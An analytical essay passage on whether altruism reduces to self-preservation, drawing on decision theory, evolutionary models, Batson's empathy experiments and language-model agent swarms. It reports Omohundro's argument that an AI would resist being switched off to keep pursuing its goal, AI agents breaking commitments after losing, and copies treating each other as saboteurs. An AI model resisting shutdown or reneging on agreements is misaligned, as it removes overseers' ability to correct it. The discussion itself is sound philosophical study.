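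A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging has the same structure. A stranger who is good at predicting behaviour tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the stranger asks for $100. If it lands heads, the stranger pays $10,000, but only to people who would have handed over the $100 on tails. Somebody who has seen tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a person disposed to pay has an expected gain of $4,950. Decision theories that recommend paying are called updateless, because the agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin landed.

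The stranger can tell who would pay, but the agents in a swarm may not be able to tell who would keep the agreement. Suppose that four of them would, and the fifth would refuse if it lost. The fifth agent's chance of success is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.46,

which is better than the 0.4 of the agents that keep their word. Being committed is therefore in an agent's interest only if the group can exclude agents that aren't, or if the agents are so alike that either all of them would comply or none would.

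Common training methods may not produce agents of this kind either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each situation from the rewards they can get from that point on. For the loser of a lottery, those rewards are higher if it refuses, and the estimate doesn't include what it could have gained by winning. A more updateless learner would also have to consider past rewards.

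Researchers have also studied learners whose rewards depend on how they would behave, as with the stranger's coin. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that learners which estimate the value of actions can only settle on a policy if it is ratifiable. Roughly, a policy is ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason to do something else. Such learners may therefore never settle on the best policy.

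Individual rewards would discourage sacrifice even if all five agents were runs of one model, with four runs benefiting for each one that loses. The four would get higher rewards, but these would reinforce what those four did, which was to accept help. Training could reinforce a commitment that all five had made in their reasoning before the draw, but even then it would favour making the commitment and breaking it after losing.

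The person who made the argument about the July agents partly withdrew it after such objections, accepting that decision theory did not straightforwardly predict the sacrifices. A model might still have learned to keep commitments, perhaps from human writing or from training in which evaluators approved of doing so. But then it is no longer clear that the model keeps them out of self-interest.

The lottery also excludes anyone who could not have gained from it. An agent that starts with a 0.9 chance of success should refuse to join, because even if winning guaranteed success, its chance before the draw would be only 0.8. Outsiders who can never help the group are excluded too. One could instead ask what an agent would have agreed to before it knew its abilities or its group. But no agent has ever been in that position, and one that keeps an agreement it never made seems to be acting on a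 principle of fairness.

### The group is my larger self

Skin cells die constantly, but we don't call this altruism, because the cells are parts of one body. If an agent is similarly part of a group, its death might be a loss that allows the larger self to survive.

In *Agent Components and the Emergence of Altruism in Social Interaction Networks*, Shafee (2009) developed this idea with a model borrowed from physics. Each agent in the model is a collection of traits and preferences linked to each other, to those of other agents and to the surroundings. Some combinations fit together better than others, and the agent changes in whatever way improves the total fit.

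The paper then considers a group that shares a faith and is losing to a group with a different one. An agent can save itself by converting. Some of the agent's preferences are tied to the faith, some belong to the agent as an individual, and others could favor either choice. If a long shared history has tied the faith closely to other members and their surroundings, this last set of preferences may favor keeping the faith. The agent then keeps it and dies, because the pattern it shares with the group will continue.

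The model predicts that the people who make sacrifices will be those with similar experiences, in a community shaped by their common beliefs. But Shafee provides no simulation or data, and no way to measure the strength of the ties separately from the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Ties count as strong if an agent dies for its faith and weak if it converts. Also, as with genes, the faith survives and the agent does not.

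Psychologists have tried to measure how far people see others as part of themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Robert Cialdini and colleagues in which participants chose between pairs of circles with varying overlap, and rated how readily they would use the word "we" for themselves and the person in need. The researchers concluded that this sense of oneness, not empathy, led people to help. Daniel Batson and colleagues found problems with the method, and when they avoided them, empathy did play a role.

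Neither the circles nor the word "we" shows that anyone believes two people are literally one person. Someone who believed they existed in two bodies would probably be delusional. People who feel close to others normally still know which of them is hurt, and a rescuer needs to know this to help well.

A 2026 proposal holds that language-model agents, unlike people, have weak boundaries between self and other. Developers reward a run for completing its task, but training changes the model that produced the run. The model learns to write text that contributes to a successful outcome, and it may not matter much which agent the text belongs to. An agent that reads a useful message from another run could continue that run's plan as if it were its own.

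This proposal might explain why agents took up each other's projects so readily in July, but it fits less well with what some of them wrote. The reluctant volunteer's gut feeling was not to throw away its own budget, and another agent cancelled its sacrifice after estimating the risk to its own task. In Anthropic's tests, copies with incompatible tasks soon treated each other as saboteurs. A defender could say that the boundary between agents weakens only when their tasks are compatible. Researchers could test the proposal by asking agents which messages they had written themselves. If weak boundaries cause the helping, agents that make more mistakes about which messages are theirs should also give up more for others.

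Without some independent test of this kind, the claim about a larger self is true by definition, and nothing an agent did could count against it. Whether a soldier dies for a friend or a stranger, that person is counted as part of the soldier's self. We would also still have to explain why some selves include strangers and others don't, which is the original question in different words. And as Batson observes, if the distinction between self and other disappears, so does the distinction between egoism and altruism. We can't then conclude that helping others is egoistic.

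Any boundary definite enough to explain anything excludes someone. In Shafee's example, it excludes the members of a rival group, whom the agent's own group may try to convert or eliminate.

### Effects and motives

All four versions can be true of some agents without showing that those agents are selfish. For example, parents' love for their children may have evolved because it helped spread the parents' genes, but the parents might never think about genes.

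Joseph Butler, an English bishop, argued against views like Hobbes' in the 1720s, using revenge as one example. A person may want an enemy to suffer and may ruin themselves to bring it about. This desire is for neither the enemy's good nor the person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the desires to preserve great works of art and to do one's moral duty. If any of these is an ultimate desire, egoism is false, though that wouldn't make altruism true.

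Butler also argued that people get pleasure from satisfying their desires only because they already want something other than pleasure. A rescuer who is happy that a stranger survived must have wanted the stranger to survive. This answers the argument that rescuers are selfish because rescuing makes them feel good. It doesn't prove that the desire was ultimate, since the rescuer might have wanted the stranger to live only to avoid feeling guilty.

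Batson's experiments tried to separate these possibilities. In one, students read notes from a lonely student called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. The researchers asked some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would know if they declined. Students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time than those who had read objectively, whether or not they believed anyone would know, so fear of disapproval doesn't seem to explain the difference.

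In another experiment, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some were free to leave if they refused, while others would have to keep watching. If empathetic people help only to end their own discomfort, they should leave when they can. Students who felt more empathy for Elaine tended to help even when leaving was easy. However, when students were told the shocks they would take were "clearly painful", even the empathetic ones helped less if they were free to leave, as egoism predicts. This is compatible with altruism, because a real desire to help can be weaker than the desire to avoid pain.

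An egoist can reply that leaving the room doesn't stop people from thinking about Elaine. A later study by Stocks and colleagues found that empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget the victim easily. But participants may have believed that God was watching despite the sealed envelopes, or wanted to follow a norm of helping. The experiments count against several forms of egoism but don't establish that altruism is the only explanation left.

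Some help may not come from an ultimate desire. Gęsiarz and Crockett argue that people can help out of a habit formed when helping was rewarded, or because evolution has built in the response. Such help can continue when no reward is available. If a person helps without wanting anything for themselves or anyone else, neither egoism nor altruism correctly explains why they helped.

An agent that was rewarded for wanting others to do well may come to want this as an end in itself. Piccinini and Schulz call this "non-classical" altruism. They accept that the desire has a selfish origin but still count it as altruistic, because what the agent wants is another's good. On this view, a model whose training rewarded concern for others could be a psychological altruist, provided that it has desires in the relevant sense.

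### Why direct concern may work better than calculation

Sober and Wilson argued in 1998 that natural selection probably wouldn't have made parents purely egoistic, because direct concern for a child is a more reliable motive. Suppose a parent has noticed that its child is in danger, and each step towards a rescue works 95% of the time. A parent who wants the child to be safe needs one step, so it acts 95% of the time. A parent who cares only about its own feelings must first become distressed and then believe that saving the child is the best way to end the distress, so it acts about 90% of the time. A parent with both motives would act 99.5% of the time if the motives failed independently.

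The argument for caring directly about a partner is stronger when agents have unreliable information. To work out what a partner's survival is worth to itself, a self-interested agent must estimate how long they will stay together, how much its help will matter and whether a replacement is available. A lost message or a false rumour can make any of these estimates wrong. An agent that cares directly about its partner needs to know only that the partner is in danger and that it can help.

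But the extra steps in egoistic motivation don't have to be unreliable. Evolution could have made parents almost automatically feel distress when their child is in danger and believe that only saving the child will relieve it. An egoistic parent would then help nearly as often as an altruistic one. Direct concern also has the disadvantage of leading agents to help when an accurate calculation would show that they shouldn't. It is the better design only where mistakes in calculation do more harm than misplaced generosity.

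### Survival as a means to something else

The claim that helping is really self-preservation assumes that survival is what agents ultimately want. In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves even if nobody had given them a desire to survive. A robot built to play chess would resist being switched off because it could no longer play chess. For such an agent, survival is only a means to its goal, and the goal may sometimes require the agent to give up its survival.

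Suppose two robots are carrying the same medicine to a patient, who needs only one of the packages. Each has a 30% chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one arrives is 51%. If the first robot gives its battery to the second and shuts down for good, the second robot's chance rises to 60%. A robot that wants only to get medicine to the patient should hand over its battery. If the second robot's chance rose only to 50%, the first should keep its battery and continue. In both cases the robot preserves itself only if that makes delivery more likely, so here it would be more accurate to call self-preservation a form of helping.

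This reversal doesn't apply to every agent. Animals that fear death probably don't first work out which of their goals it would interrupt, and a person can want to live for its own sake and also want a friend to live. But the desire for the friend to live doesn't have to come from the person's own desire to live.

### Behaviour that would tell them apart

The four versions make different predictions about help that is unseen, help in a last round, and help to strangers who can be replaced.

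| Why the agent helps | Unseen help | Last-round help | Help to a replaceable stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others keep it alive | Only for partners it needs | No | No |
| Its genes or copies survive | For relatives and copies | For relatives and copies | Only if the stranger is likely to share the trait |
| It would have agreed in advance | If the agreement covers the case | If the agreement covers the case | Only if the stranger could have been in the lottery |
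| The group is its larger self | For members | For members | Only if the stranger is a member |
| It cares directly about others | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reputation can't explain help that nobody sees, but most other explanations remain possible. Unseen help does count against the first version of the self-preservation claim when the recipient is of no use to the helper, as in the "asocial" version of Pleasant and Barclay's experiment, where most people still paid.

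Help in a round that the players know is the last is harder to explain as self-preservation, because the helper cannot benefit later. In the second experiment by Long and Teplica, Llama 4 always defected in the final round whatever its instructions, but Qwen3 did not. A clearer case is that some of the July agents arranged for information to reach others after their own runs had ended. But the recipients were mostly copies of the helper, so this doesn't show whether the help came from direct concern for others, an interest in copies, or a weak boundary between self and other.

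A more demanding test would combine all three conditions. An agent in its last round could secretly give up something valuable to save an unrelated stranger whom others could easily replace. If the agent did so knowingly, anyone who still called this self-preservation would have to count the stranger as part of the agent's self.

Habit, a norm or direct concern could each still explain the help, but unreliable messages can help distinguish them. Suppose the agent can help only by sending a warning, and it learns that its warnings no longer arrive. An agent that wants the stranger to live should stop sending them and look for another way to help. An agent acting from habit will probably keep sending them for a while, and one following a norm may continue for as long as it believes others expect it to try.
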